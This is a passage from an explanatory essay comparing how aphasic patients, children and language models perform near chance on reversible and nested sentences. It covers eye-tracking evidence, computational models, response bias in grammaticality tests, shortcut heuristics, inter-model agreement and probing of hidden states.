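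The eye movements are the main evidence. The researchers divided each sentence into the first noun phrase, the verb and the second noun phrase, followed by the silence before the answer. They then compared how often people looked at each picture:

| | Subject-first sentences | Object-first sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy people | Preferred the correct picture from the second noun phrase onwards | Preferred the correct picture from the verb onwards |
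| Patients, right answers | Preferred the correct picture only after the sentence ended | Preferred the correct picture from the verb onwards |
| Patients, wrong answers | Looked more at the wrong picture at first, less so at the verb, then more again after the end | Preferred the wrong picture at the verb, wavered at the second noun phrase, then preferred the wrong one again after the end |

Healthy people settled on an interpretation earlier in the object-first sentences because *den Sohn* can only be the one being caught. *Der Sohn* leaves the roles open a little longer because the sentence could still be passive, as in *Der Sohn wird vom Vater gefangen* ("The son is being caught by the father").

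### Does the gaze rule out guessing?

The argument that Hanne and colleagues make against guessing has four premises:

1. A patient who guesses has no settled interpretation of the sentence until the moment of choosing.
2. Listeners look at the picture that fits their current interpretation, so a guesser should look at both pictures equally throughout the sentence.
3. The patients didn't. They looked more at the correct picture on sentences they got right and more at the wrong one on sentences they got wrong.
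4. On the object-first sentences they got right, their gaze followed the same course as that of healthy people.

They conclude that patients parsed some sentences normally and others wrongly. Members of the same Potsdam group later made the stronger claim that correct answers always come from near-normal parsing, even in a patient whose overall score is at chance. That can't be true of subject-first sentences if patients fall back on the first-noun rule when parsing fails, because the rule gives the right answer for those sentences.

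The first premise is also doubtful, because a guesser may choose a picture early and then keep looking at it. Suppose a patient chooses one of the two pictures at random as soon as they appear and spends 70% of the time looking at it. Across all trials, the patient looks at the correct picture half the time. But if we sort the trials by answer, the patient looks at the correct picture 70% of the time on correct trials and 30% of the time on incorrect ones. Sorting by answer produces the difference in the third premise, even though the patient hasn't understood any of the sentences.

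Differences in timing are harder to explain by guessing, because someone who ignores the articles has no reason to settle on a picture earlier in one kind of sentence than in the other. On the sentences they got right, the patients preferred the correct picture from the verb onwards when the object came first, but only after the sentence ended when the subject came first. This suggests that they responded to *den*. However, on the object-first sentences they got wrong, a preference for the wrong picture also appeared at the verb. Hearing *den* may have led them to settle on a picture early without helping them identify the right one. The timings also come from separate significance tests on each part of the sentence, and a result that is significant in one part but not in another doesn't establish that the two parts differ.

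Hanne and colleagues suggest that patients may choose between the two analyses at random near the start and then be unable to revise their choice. If that choice is unrelated to the word order, it is hard to distinguish from an early guess.

Better evidence that the patients were sensitive to grammar comes from their eye movements on the object-first sentences they got wrong. They looked more at the correct picture during the second noun phrase, when *der Vater* identified the father as the catcher. Sorting by answer can't easily explain this, because the patients chose the wrong picture in all of these trials. But the shift was small and brief, and it comes from about 75 trials.

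The accuracy scores show that the patients were not guessing across the whole test. They took the first noun to be the catcher on 80.3% of the subject-first sentences and 53.6% of the object-first ones, whereas a guesser, as defined here, would do so equally often on both. They may have been guessing on the object-first sentences alone, as Grodzinsky's account allows, but to do that they must have registered something about the structure of those sentences.

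Intermittent parsing also fits these two scores. Suppose that parsing succeeds equally often on both kinds of sentence, and that when it fails, patients favour the first noun equally on both. The scores then imply that parsing succeeds about 27% of the time and that after a failure, patients pick the first noun about 73% of the time. On these assumptions, about four in ten of the correct object-first answers would be lucky guesses. But a weak grammatical signal on every sentence, combined with a bias towards the first noun, would produce the same scores even if parsing never fully succeeded. The accuracy data can't separate intermittent deficiency from weakened syntax, and sorting the gaze data by answer doesn't help much.

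A better test would compare trials in which patients made the same choice but the grammatical cue arrived at different times. If their eyes moved earlier when the cue came earlier, their choices could not explain the difference.

### A second experiment, with four pictures

Schumacher, Cazzoli and colleagues (2015), in *Cue Recognition and Integration*, tested 12 patients with several kinds of aphasia and 50 healthy people. A typical object-first sentence was *Den Mann mit dem Korb fotografiert das Kind* ("The child is photographing the man with the basket"). Participants chose among four pictures, which varied both who was taking the photograph and who had the basket, so chance was 25%. Patients were right on 36% of these sentences and healthy people on 68%. On subject-first sentences, both groups scored above 90%.

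When healthy people answered an object-first sentence correctly, they preferred the right picture as soon as they heard *mit dem Korb*, by which point the words had ruled out the other three. Patients who answered correctly showed no significant preference for any picture until the sentence was over. When they answered incorrectly, both groups turned from the verb onwards to a picture with the roles reversed, as if they had heard *der* instead of *den*.

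Hanne and colleagues found that patients resembled healthy people when they answered correctly but not when they answered incorrectly. Schumacher and colleagues found almost the opposite. Their patients differed from healthy people in how they reached correct answers, but not in how they reached incorrect ones.

Differences between the test sentences may explain part of the disagreement. *Das Kind* has the same form as subject and as object, so a listener who missed *den* had no second cue, whereas in Hanne's sentences *der Vater* provided one. Schumacher and colleagues also warn that their patient group was much smaller than their healthy group, which made a preference harder to detect. Still, we would expect a late preference for the right picture both from a patient who works the sentence out slowly and from one who guesses at the end.

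The scores of individual patients are more informative than the average of 36%. Each patient heard 12 object-first sentences. If a patient could match the basket to the right person but guessed who was taking the photograph, they would be choosing between two pictures and would get about six sentences right. Four of the 12 patients got one or none right, and a patient guessing this way would score that low only about once in 300 tries. Two others got nine right. Some patients therefore seem to have systematically reversed the roles, while others often understood them correctly. The average of such different scores can be close to chance even if nobody guesses.

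### Computer models of the patients

Patil and colleagues turned the competing theories into computer programs and compared them with the data from Hanne's seven patients. They started from an existing model of how healthy people parse sentences. They represented slowed processing by making every processing step take longer, intermittent deficiency by adding random noise to the parsing steps, and trace deletion by leaving the traces out of the sentence structure. The model with both slowing and noise matched the accuracy, response times and eye movements best, and the amounts of each differed from patient to patient. This counts against the two versions of trace deletion they programmed. It doesn't settle the objection about early guesses, because a different model of guessing might fit the same data.

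Mätzig, Vasishth and colleagues (2017), in *A computational investigation of sources of variability in sentence comprehension difficulty*, used a larger dataset from 56 patients and 46 healthy people who heard sentences such as *The woman who the girl hugged washed the boy*. They varied the speed of a similar model, its noise and the amount of activation available for retrieving words from memory, and looked for the settings that best reproduced each person's accuracy. On simple object relatives, the best fit had more noise than the standard setting for 53 of the patients, but also for 36 of the healthy people.

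Because a person's accuracy on one sentence type is a single number, many combinations of the model's three settings can reproduce it. When several fitted equally well, Mätzig and colleagues averaged them. Their model had no rule of thumb to fall back on, and every parsing failure counted as a wrong answer. It can show how much noise or slowing would be enough to explain a patient's score, but not whether the patient guessed.

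In *Similarity-Based Interference in Sentence Comprehension in Aphasia*, Lissón, Paape and colleagues (2023) found that the most successful model on relative clauses was one that treats the problem as one of memory. In *The girl who the boy greeted*, a listener who reaches *greeted* has to retrieve the person who did the greeting. *The boy* matches all the requirements, but *the girl* matches some of them and can come to mind by mistake. In patients, more noise in memory would make such mistakes more common. Lissón and colleagues found support for intermittent deficiency, slow syntax and reduced resources, and less support for slow access to word meanings.

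The rival model that Lissón and colleagues tested allowed for a second attempt after a failed retrieval. In the original version of that model, the second attempt always succeeded, so right answers should have been slower on average than wrong ones. But patients are often slower when they are wrong, so Lissón and colleagues used a version in which the second attempt can also fail. In that version, a slow wrong answer may come from a patient who noticed a problem and couldn't repair it. The evidence on speed is mixed, though. Schumacher and colleagues inferred from patients' eye movements that they reach wrong interpretations faster than right ones.

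Together, the models make some combination of slowness and unreliability more plausible than a permanent loss of traces. They do not show whether a patient's correct answers come from normal parsing, from late revision or partly from luck.

### Children who start a computation and can't finish it

Grodzinsky also used guessing to explain children's errors, this time without proposing that any grammar was lost. About half the time, many young children accept *Mama Bear is touching her* as a description of Mama Bear touching herself. Grodzinsky and Reinhart (1993), in *The Innateness of Binding and Coreference*, argue that these children know the grammatical rules for pronouns but can't complete a further step the sentence requires.

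Grammar prevents *her* from depending on *Mama Bear* in the way that *herself* does, but two expressions can also happen to refer to the same individual. The step that rules this out is a comparison in which the listener has to construct the alternative *Mama Bear is touching herself*, keep both versions in mind and check whether they would mean the same thing in the context. If they would, the listener rejects the reading in which *her* refers to Mama Bear. On Grodzinsky and Reinhart's account, children begin this comparison, run out of working memory and guess.

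The account explains why children do much better on *Every bear is touching her*. *Every bear* doesn't refer to a particular individual, so *her* can't happen to refer to the same one, and the grammar alone rules out the reading in which each bear touches herself, without a comparison. This contrast is more informative than the chance score because only one of the two sentences requires the step that supposedly fails.

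Reinhart later predicted chance performance on other sentences that require such comparisons, and Mandarin-speaking five-year-olds performed around chance on one type. That result fits the theory, but children who never began the comparison could also score at chance. Evidence about what children do while listening would be more useful. Love, Walenski and Swinney (2009), in *Slowed Speech Input has a Differential Impact on On-line and Off-line Processing*, note that children as young as four process pronouns much as adults do while listening, although their final answers suggest a delay. This could mean that the comparison starts normally and fails later, or that the children have trouble answering the question.

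### What carries over to language models

The objection about sorting by answer also applies to language models. If a researcher divides a model's hidden states into those that preceded the answer "the dog" and those that preceded "the cat", the two groups will differ in the final layers even if the model is guessing, because those states determine the answer. Comparing sentences that have different structures but received the same answer is more informative. The difference should also first appear at the word that reveals the structure, and the same check applies to layer-by-layer measures.

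Intermittent deficiency applies less well to language models. A patient's resources may fluctuate, so the patient can understand a sentence in the morning and misunderstand it in the afternoon. A language model run without randomness gives the same answer to the same item every time, so if its procedure works only sometimes, the cause must be a difference between the items. Reaction times also have no close counterpart when a model answers immediately, because every token passes through the same number of layers.

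Patients also had a normal adult grammar before their illness, so it is reasonable to ask whether they still have it. A small language model may never have learned the construction. In this respect it is more like a child, and its fixed number of layers could limit its computation somewhat as working memory limits a child's. Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B improved greatly on nested clauses when they could reason step by step, which is consistent with such a limit but doesn't prove it.

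Researchers have also damaged language models to imitate aphasia. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes disabling attention heads until a model's storytelling resembled that of patients. On 15 short questions testing comprehension and repetition, the damaged models had a median score of 4, compared with 8.5 for the same models intact. The published scores combine the two abilities and don't include a test on reversible sentences, so it is still unknown whether this kind of damage would leave a model able to understand *the dog that chased the cat* but at chance on *the dog that the cat chased*.

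## What answer patterns reveal beyond accuracy

A model can score near chance because of how the tester asked the question. It makes sense to rule this out, by testing the model on the same sentences in another format, before looking for patterns in its errors.

### Asking whether a sentence is grammatical

The best-known dispute over test format began when Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, asked three OpenAI models "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" They used 80 sentences, ten for each of eight phenomena such as nested clauses, plural agreement and the order of adjectives. Half of the sentences were grammatical, and each model judged every sentence ten times. The models date from 2022 and early 2023, so the results are now history, but they show how much a single accuracy figure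 can hide:

| Model | Accuracy | "Yes" answers | Right on grammatical sentences | Right on ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 59% | 60% | 69% | 49% |
| text-davinci-003 | 56% | 89% | 95% | 17% |
| ChatGPT | 57% | 75% | 82% | 32% |

The last two columns can be calculated from the other figures because half of the sentences were grammatical. The three accuracies are almost the same, but text-davinci-003 accepted nearly every sentence, while text-davinci-002 accepted about half of the ungrammatical ones.

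A model that guesses says "yes" equally often to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. These models said it 11 to 18 percentage points more often to the grammatical ones, so they had some sensitivity to grammar beneath the bias. Psychologists measure such sensitivity with d′:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The sensitivity measure d′ is z(H) − z(F), where H is the rate of "yes" answers to grammatical sentences, F is the rate for ungrammatical ones, and z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve. A model that guesses has a d′ of zero, however strongly it prefers "yes", because its H and F are equal. Dentella and colleagues obtained an average d′ of 0.63.

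They also stressed that the answers were unstable. On average, a model gave its less common answer to a sentence 1.84 times in ten. A model that flipped a coin would do so 3.8 times in ten, and three models that said "yes" at the rates in the table, regardless of the sentence, would average about 2.4. The real models were steadier than that, which is further evidence that their answers depended partly on the sentence. Taking each model's majority answer did not fix the low accuracy, because 85% of the majority answers were "yes".

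Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, replied that asking a model whether a sentence is grammatically correct tests its understanding of that term as well as its knowledge of grammar. They instead turned each sentence into a minimal pair and checked which version the models gave the higher probability. The models scored at or near 100% on everything except nested clauses. People in the original study also did badly on those, getting 47.1% right. The ungrammatical examples leave out a verb, such as *won* in a sentence about a trophy that an athlete won, and the omission is easy to miss in a sentence with two nested clauses.

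In the original comparison, people also pressed one of two keys, while the models could answer freely. When Hu and colleagues gave the models the same instructions as the people, the bias towards "yes" disappeared in every model except text-davinci-002. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 then did better than people. But text-davinci-003 stayed near chance even without the bias, so the bias can't have been its only problem.

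Some of the "errors" were disagreements about the right answer. Dentella and colleagues counted *Gary still perhaps drives to work* as ungrammatical, but the people in their study accepted such sentences in 43% of their judgements.

### What probabilities can and can't measure

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain why no probability threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, even for a model with perfect grammar. Critics of minimal pairs argue that a model that has learned the grammar should have such a threshold, since people can judge a sentence without seeing an alternative.

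In their framework, a writer starts with a message m and puts it into words, with a small probability ε of making a mistake. If K different mistakes are possible, then approximately:

P(correct sentence) = P(m) × (1 − ε)

P(sentence with one particular mistake) = P(m) × (1 − ε) × ε / K

Dividing the first by the second gives K/ε. The probability of the message cancels out, leaving only the effect of the grammar. If the two sentences express different messages, their probabilities don't cancel, and a common message can outweigh a grammatical mistake. GPT-2 gives *The moon emerge* a higher probability than *The moons emerge*, presumably because people write about one moon far more often than about several.

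Tests on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese supported the framework. The probabilities of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences overlapped heavily when the sentences were not paired, but probability differences within pairs correlated with differences in people's judgements. A badly matched test can therefore produce a chance score by itself. If the ungrammatical sentence has the more likely message in half of the pairs, and the message always affects probability more than the grammar does, a model will score 50% however much grammar it has learned.

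A model's probabilities and its answers to questions can also disagree on individual items. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, compared the two in 21 open models on more than 1,000 minimal pairs. Most of the models were accurate by both measures, but the agreement between the measures was low, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A model's answers also predicted its own probabilities no better than those of a near-identical model trained from a different random start.

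Song and colleagues found that models with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better when tested by comparing the probabilities they gave to the sentences in minimal pairs, while larger models did better when asked directly. A failure on direct questions is therefore weak evidence that the small models, which account for most chance scores on hard sentences, lack the grammar. But a good score on minimal pairs doesn't show that a model can use the same information to answer a question.

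### Nested clauses, with and without examples

A similar dispute concerns nested clauses. *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2021) tested four sizes of GPT-2 by giving them the beginning of a sentence and comparing the probabilities of a singular and a plural verb. After an opening like *The keys that the man*, the models almost always preferred *holds* to *hold*. After *The keys that the man near the cabinets*, they preferred *hold*, the wrong form, more than half the time.

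This below-chance result concerns just one of the eight combinations of singular and plural nouns, in which *man* is singular and the other two nouns are plural. If the models simply matched the verb to the nearest noun, they would also have failed on *The key that the man near the cabinets*, but they did not fall below chance there. The models also made more errors on singular verbs than on plural ones throughout. The two plural nouns probably biased the models towards a plural verb, in addition to a general preference for plurals.

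Lampinen (2024), in *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?*, objected to the comparison with people because they got 40 practice trials and feedback on every answer, in an Italian version of the test, whereas the models got no preparation. Without examples, Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, was also below chance in two conditions. With two short examples, such as *The computer that the children build is fancy*, it made fewer errors than people in every condition. With eight examples, its error rate was under 10% in every condition.

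Two sentences probably did not teach Chinchilla any new grammar. Lampinen also tested the model with eight examples that had no nested clauses, and it still did much better than people in the hardest condition. Lampinen suggests that a fixed response bias decides the answer when the evidence from the sentence is weak, and that examples strengthen that evidence by making it clearer what kind of text should follow. On this account, a preference for plural verbs does no harm on easy sentences but reverses the answer on hard ones.

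Lampinen also reanalysed the human data. People were not clearly better than chance on the first sentence of the hardest type they saw after practice. They seemed to improve as they saw more of these sentences, but the trend fell just short of statistical significance, and only 55 people finished the experiment, each seeing that type five times.

Linguists distinguish competence, which is what a speaker knows, from performance, which is what the speaker manages on a given occasion. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) argues that current models show no such distinction, and that there is no reason to think more time or working memory would change how they handle nested clauses. However, some models do better on nested clauses when they can reason in writing, which counts against this view, and Lampinen's results show that a model's score can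 understate its ability.

### Changing the question but not the sentence

Once the format is fair, a tester can vary the question and see which answers change. Repeating the question word for word is the least useful test. Even when the model samples its answers, ten repetitions give only a rough estimate of a probability that the tester can often read directly from the model.

Rewording the question is more useful if it reverses the right answer. Suppose a tester asks "Did the dog chase the cat?" and "Did the cat chase the dog?" about each phrase in a balanced set of subject and object relatives. Three models that all score 50% would give very different pairs of answers:

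| What the model does | Both right | One right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at random | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Always says "yes" | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Treats the first animal as the chaser | 50% | 0% | 50% |

Goldberg and colleagues found that both people and models had particular trouble with questions about actions that are often mutual, such as kissing. If John kissed Mary, it is reasonable to suspect that Mary also kissed John, so answering "yes" to both "Did John kiss Mary?" and "Did Mary kiss John?" may reflect an ordinary inference.

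Swapping the order of the answer options reveals position bias and can also expose a format that doesn't work at all. Huynh (2026), in *Consistency Without Alignment*, tested small models on a word-choice task with lettered options. In all 32 combinations of model, question type and labelling, the models picked the same option after reordering no more often than chance would predict. Huynh therefore dropped the letters and scored the text of each option instead.

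A forced choice can hide a small effect of structure behind a fixed preference for one answer. To separate the two, the tester measures the preference for "the dog" over "the cat" in log-probability, once for a phrase in which the dog does the chasing (Δ_dog) and once for the matching phrase in which the cat does (Δ_cat). Then:

fixed preference = (Δ_dog + Δ_cat) / 2

effect of structure = (Δ_dog − Δ_cat) / 2

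If a model ignores who chased whom, the effect of structure averages to zero over many pairs. If the average effect is reliably positive, the phrase's structure, or something correlated with it, is shifting the model's probabilities in the right direction.

The margin by which a model prefers one option to another can be informative. In Hu and colleagues' reply to Dentella, the more strongly a model preferred a sentence to its partner, the more likely people were to accept it, with correlations of about 0.7. But these margins depend on the scoring method. Longer options tend to get lower probabilities, and testers correct for this in different ways. Huynh compared three scoring rules, which agreed on the model's choice only about 60% of the time. Testers can avoid much of this problem by using single-token options.

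### Sorting items by the answer a shortcut would give

To find out whether a model uses a surface rule, a tester can separate the items on which the rule gives the right answer from those on which it gives the wrong one. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, did this with natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. They trained 100 copies of BERT on the same examples. The copies differed only in the order of the examples and in the starting weights of the small classifier that gives the answer. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on HANS, a set of sentences built around three shortcuts:

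| The shortcut says the second sentence follows if it … | Accuracy when the shortcut is right | Accuracy when it is wrong | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| uses only words from the first | 96% | 28% | 62% |
| is an unbroken stretch of the first | 99% | 5% | 52% |
| is a complete grammatical unit of the first | 99% | 13% | 56% |

The models were almost always right on one half of the items and almost always wrong on the other, so their 52% average only looks like guessing. For example, they wrongly accepted that *The doctor near the actor danced* implies *The actor danced*. The split alone doesn't prove that they used the shortcut, because a model that always says "follows" would produce a similar split. But such a model could not have reached 84% on the ordinary test, which has three possible answers.

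On that ordinary test, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Their scores on HANS varied far more. In one type of item, the correct answer is that *The doctor visited the lawyer* doesn't imply *The lawyer visited the doctor*. Accuracy on these items ranged from 0% to 66%, with a mean of 19%. Another type pairs a sentence like *The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists* with *The presidents saw the tourists*. Mean accuracy on these was 45%, close to the chance level of 50%, but single copies scored from 12% to 72%. A researcher who had trained only one copy could have reported a systematic error, a chance score or a modest success.

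Some variation between training runs comes from the particular items in the test. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separates this noise from real differences, using 1,000 training runs for each of two sizes of BERT on another language task. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but an estimated 0.21 with the noise removed. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of the variation was real. The differences between McCoy and colleagues' copies must also be mostly real. The copies' scores on the doctor-and-lawyer items had a standard deviation of 17 points, and sampling noise alone would produce at most 5 points, even with only 100 items.

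Later researchers found that the 100 copies fall into two groups. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), one group used grammatical features with some success and the other relied on which words the sentences shared. An average over all 100 copies therefore describes neither group well. The two groups also occupy separate regions in the space of possible weights, which suggests that they learned different solutions to the same training task.

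The training data can also affect which solution a model learns. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) reports that training on nested clauses made a language model more likely to use rules based on sentence structure than on word order. Companies rarely release several copies of a large model trained from different random starts, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a chance score is typical of the training method or an accident of one run.

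### Plausible and implausible nested sentences

World knowledge is another shortcut. Madhusudan and colleagues tested for it with 360 sentences containing nested clauses, half plausible and half implausible. In each implausible sentence, they gave every noun a verb that belongs to the next noun, as in *The horse that the elephant neighed at trumpeted*. A model that relies on what animals usually do will pick a particular wrong answer for these sentences.

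The table shows accuracy on the easiest questions, such as "Who startled the dog?" and "What did the dog do?", when the models answered without reasoning first. Each cell gives accuracy on plausible sentences, then on implausible ones.

| Levels of nesting | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3 | Picking another noun at random ("who" questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% / 95% | 97% / 98% | 100% / 95% | 100% |
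| 2 | 88% / 82% | 90% / 67% | 75% / 61% | 50% |
| 3 | 84% / 67% | 82% / 54% | 68% / 49% | 33% |
| 4 | 87% / 53% | 70% / 37% | 59% / 33% | 25% |
| 5 | 84% / 51% | 63% / 33% | 54% / 26% | 20% |
| 6 | 81% / 43% | 55% / 33% | 46% / 20% | 17% |

The questions are open-ended, so the test has no fixed chance level, but the last column gives a rough estimate. A sentence with n levels of nesting has n + 1 nouns, and the question already names one of them, so a model that picks one of the others at random is right 1/n of the time. With one level, only one other noun is left, so the model can answer "Who startled the dog?" without using any grammar. At five levels, Claude's 51% on implausible sentences is well above the random rate of 20%, though it would be near chance on a two-choice test. DeepSeek's 20% at six levels is close to the random rate, although the scores also include "what did it do" questions,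 which are harder to get right by luck.

Claude's score fell 18 points on the plausible sentences and 52 points on the implausible ones between one level and six. We would expect similar drops if it had relied on structure alone. The models probably relied more on world knowledge as the structure got harder, which kept their scores up on plausible sentences. When Claude could reason before answering, the gap between the two types at six levels shrank to 3 points.

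The gap is only a rough measure of how much a model uses world knowledge, because the two sets differ in other ways. GPT-4 wrote the plausible sentences, while an algorithm assembled the implausible ones, some with long and unusual verb phrases such as *blared the siren at*. A more direct test would look at which wrong answers the models gave. If a model wrongly answers that the horse did the neighing, it is following world knowledge. If its wrong answers are spread evenly over the nouns, it is probably losing track of the sentence.

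*A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (2020) avoids open answers by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to *The painting that the artist painted deteriorated* and *The painting that the artist deteriorated painted*, so chance is 50%. World knowledge shows which verb belongs to which noun, and the model has to put the verbs in the right order. A model could still succeed just because *painted* often follows *artist*. A harder version reduces this risk by inserting *who lived long ago* between the two words.

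### Agreement between models

If two models make the same mistakes, their errors probably have a common cause. But two accurate models will agree on most items anyway, simply because they are both right. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the two models give the same answer, and p_e is the share expected if their answers were unrelated. There are several ways to calculate p_e, but to find agreement beyond what accuracy explains, the tester calculates it by assuming that the models make their errors independently.

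On the ordinary test, an average pair of McCoy and colleagues' copies gave the same answer to 93.1% of the questions. Each copy was right about 84% of the time. With independent errors, both would be right on 0.84² = 70.6% of the questions. They would also choose the same one of the two wrong answers on about 0.16² × ½ = 1.3%, which makes p_e 0.719. Then:

κ = (0.931 − 0.719) / (1 − 0.719) = 0.75

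All 100 copies were wrong on the same 526 of the 9,815 questions, far more shared errors than we would expect from their accuracy.

The calculation treats all items as equally hard, so kappa may be high just because some items are too hard for everyone or the answer key is wrong. McCoy and colleagues thought that some of the 526 questions had incorrect labels. *Puzzling-Bench* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine current models on puzzles written by people and found that the models' failures were also strongly correlated. The best model, GPT-6.1, solved about three quarters of the puzzles in the main comparison, but all nine models failed on 17 puzzles.

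Agreement between models is especially useful when they score near chance. If two models each score 50% on a two-option test and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on about half of the items, and kappa will be near zero, usually between −0.2 and 0.2 on a 100-item test. If they follow the same surface rule, kappa will be close to 1.

A shared response bias can also produce agreement. Two models that each choose the first option 90% of the time will agree on 82% of the items even if their choices are otherwise unrelated. The tester can remove this effect by calculating p_e, the agreement expected by chance, from how often each model chooses each option. A high kappa then means that both models respond to something in the items, though not necessarily their grammar.

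### Consistent answers that miss the point

Huynh's study shows that a model can answer consistently and still perform poorly. In the main task, the model is given two objects, such as a grapefruit and a faucet, and must choose one of six size descriptions to help a listener pick out that pair from 100 possibilities. Because the task is so restricted, Huynh could calculate exactly how helpful each description was and how well a random choice would do.

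Huynh measured item sensitivity by reordering the options and checking whether the model made the same choice. A model that picks one description 93% of the time, regardless of the objects, will repeat its choice about 87% of the time. Huynh therefore subtracted the consistency that the model's general preferences would produce and called the rest "excess".

Scoring seven models by three rules gave 21 combinations. All had positive excess, from 0.024 to 0.260, so every model's choice depended on the objects. Yet in 8 combinations, the descriptions were not significantly more helpful to the listener than random ones. Correcting for running 21 tests raised that number to 11. Under one scoring rule, the base version of Qwen3-8B had the fourth-highest excess of all, but it scored 0.481 for helpfulness, on a scale where the most helpful description scores 1 and a random one averages 0.459. Across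 the 21 combinations, the correlation between excess and distance from random was only 0.30.

These results don't prove that the eight models were choosing at random. The test had 125 items and the error ranges were about 0.06 either way, so the test could have missed a small real advantage. The models were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and the task concerns word meanings, not grammar. But on any test, a model can respond to an item without responding to the relevant part of it. Huynh could not identify what the models were responding to.

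In a test on relative clauses, a model that always names the first animal in the sentence is perfectly consistent. It gives the same answer however the tester orders the options or words the question, and it switches from "the dog" to "the cat" when the cat comes first. If the tester records the answers by name and each animal comes first equally often, the model's excess is 0.5, the highest possible with two equally common answers. If the tester records them as "first animal" or "second animal", the excess is zero. Either way, the model scores 50% and its answers carry no information about which animal did the chasing.

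Consistency across option orders can rule out a preference for a position, and consistency above what a fixed preference for one answer would produce can rule out that preference. Neither shows that the model used the grammar. To test that, the tester has to keep the words the same, change who did what to whom, and check that the answer changes accordingly, using items where the likely surface rules predict something else. Inconsistent answers don't show that the model failed to analyse the sentence, because a strong position bias can hide a correct analysis.

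## What can be decoded from hidden states, and what that shows

If a bias hides a correct analysis, the analysis should still be in the model's hidden states, where researchers look for it with probes. A high probe score could mean that the model worked something out and then failed to use it, as researchers often conclude, but there are other possible explanations.

### How a linear probe works

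Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model has worked out who did the chasing in phrases like *the dog that the cat chased*. The researcher runs the model on a few thousand such phrases and saves the hidden state at one layer after the last word of each. In the smallest GPT-2, that state is a list h of 768 numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and converts the total into a probability:

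P(the dog did the chasing) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If the state had only two numbers, 2 and −1, and the probe had weights of 1.5 and 0.5 and b = −1, the total would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which gives a probability of 82%.

The probe learns its weights from phrases with known answers, while the language model's own weights stay fixed. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, train their probe by minimising this quantity:

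−(1/N) × Σ log P(correct label of sentence i) + α‖w‖²

The first part shrinks as the probe gives the correct labels higher probabilities. The second part penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise the training sentences, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The researcher then tests the probe on new phrases.

The structural probe that John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced in 2019 recovers a sentence's whole dependency tree, a diagram that links each word to the word it depends on. In *the dog that the cat chased*, *chased* links to *dog*, *cat* and *that*, and each *the* links to its noun. The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them, so *dog* and *cat* are two links apart.

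Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, set out the method. The probe subtracts one word's hidden state from another's, multiplies the difference by a matrix B, and takes the squared length of the result:

predicted distance between words i and j = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

Training adjusts B to bring these predictions as close as possible to the true distances in thousands of parsed sentences. For a new sentence, an algorithm picks the set of links that joins all the words with the smallest total predicted distance. The score is the share of true links it recovers, so recovering four of the five links in the phrase above would give 80%.

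### From a decodable structure to a partial procedure

Probes support the diagnosis of a partial procedure through an argument with four premises:

1. A probe can recover the structure of a sentence from the model's hidden states.
2. It can do so on the items that the model answers wrongly.
3. The model worked out the structure, and the probe only read it off.
4. This structure is what the model needs to answer the question.

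If all four are true, the model completed some of the necessary steps on those items and went wrong afterwards. It might still have ignored the structure when it chose its answer, and only an experiment that changes the hidden states can show whether it did.

There is good evidence that probes can recover much of a sentence's structure. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that structural probes recover links between words far more accurately than the same procedure applied to the raw hidden states. The other three premises are harder to establish.

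### Did the model work it out, or did the probe?

Hidden states contain a lot of information about which words came before and in what order. In the two dog-and-cat phrases, the word after *that* is *the* in the object relative and *chased* in the subject relative. A probe that tells the two kinds of clause apart may therefore be detecting only that word. Probes for who leaves in *John promised Mary to leave* have the same problem, because the verb *promised* is enough to show which noun is correct.

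Who did the chasing depends on which animal comes first and what kind of clause follows. The dog is the chaser if it comes first in a subject relative or second in an object relative. If the hidden state encoded these two facts only separately, a linear probe could get at most three of the four combinations right, or 75%. It could do better only if the network had already combined them. A larger probe with layers of its own could combine the facts itself, which is why researchers limit a probe's capacity.

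A linear probe can partly succeed even on a network that has learned nothing, because random weights also combine their inputs, and some of the hundreds of resulting numbers may happen to reflect the right combination. He, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, note that probes can do surprisingly well on untrained or random representations. Researchers can measure this effect by training the same probe on a copy of the model with random weights. Only the amount by which the probe does better on the trained model is evidence of something the model learned.

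He and colleagues used a weaker baseline, training the probe on random lists of numbers, one for each sentence. This can reveal a probe that memorises sentences but not one that relies on individual words, because the random numbers contain no information about the words.

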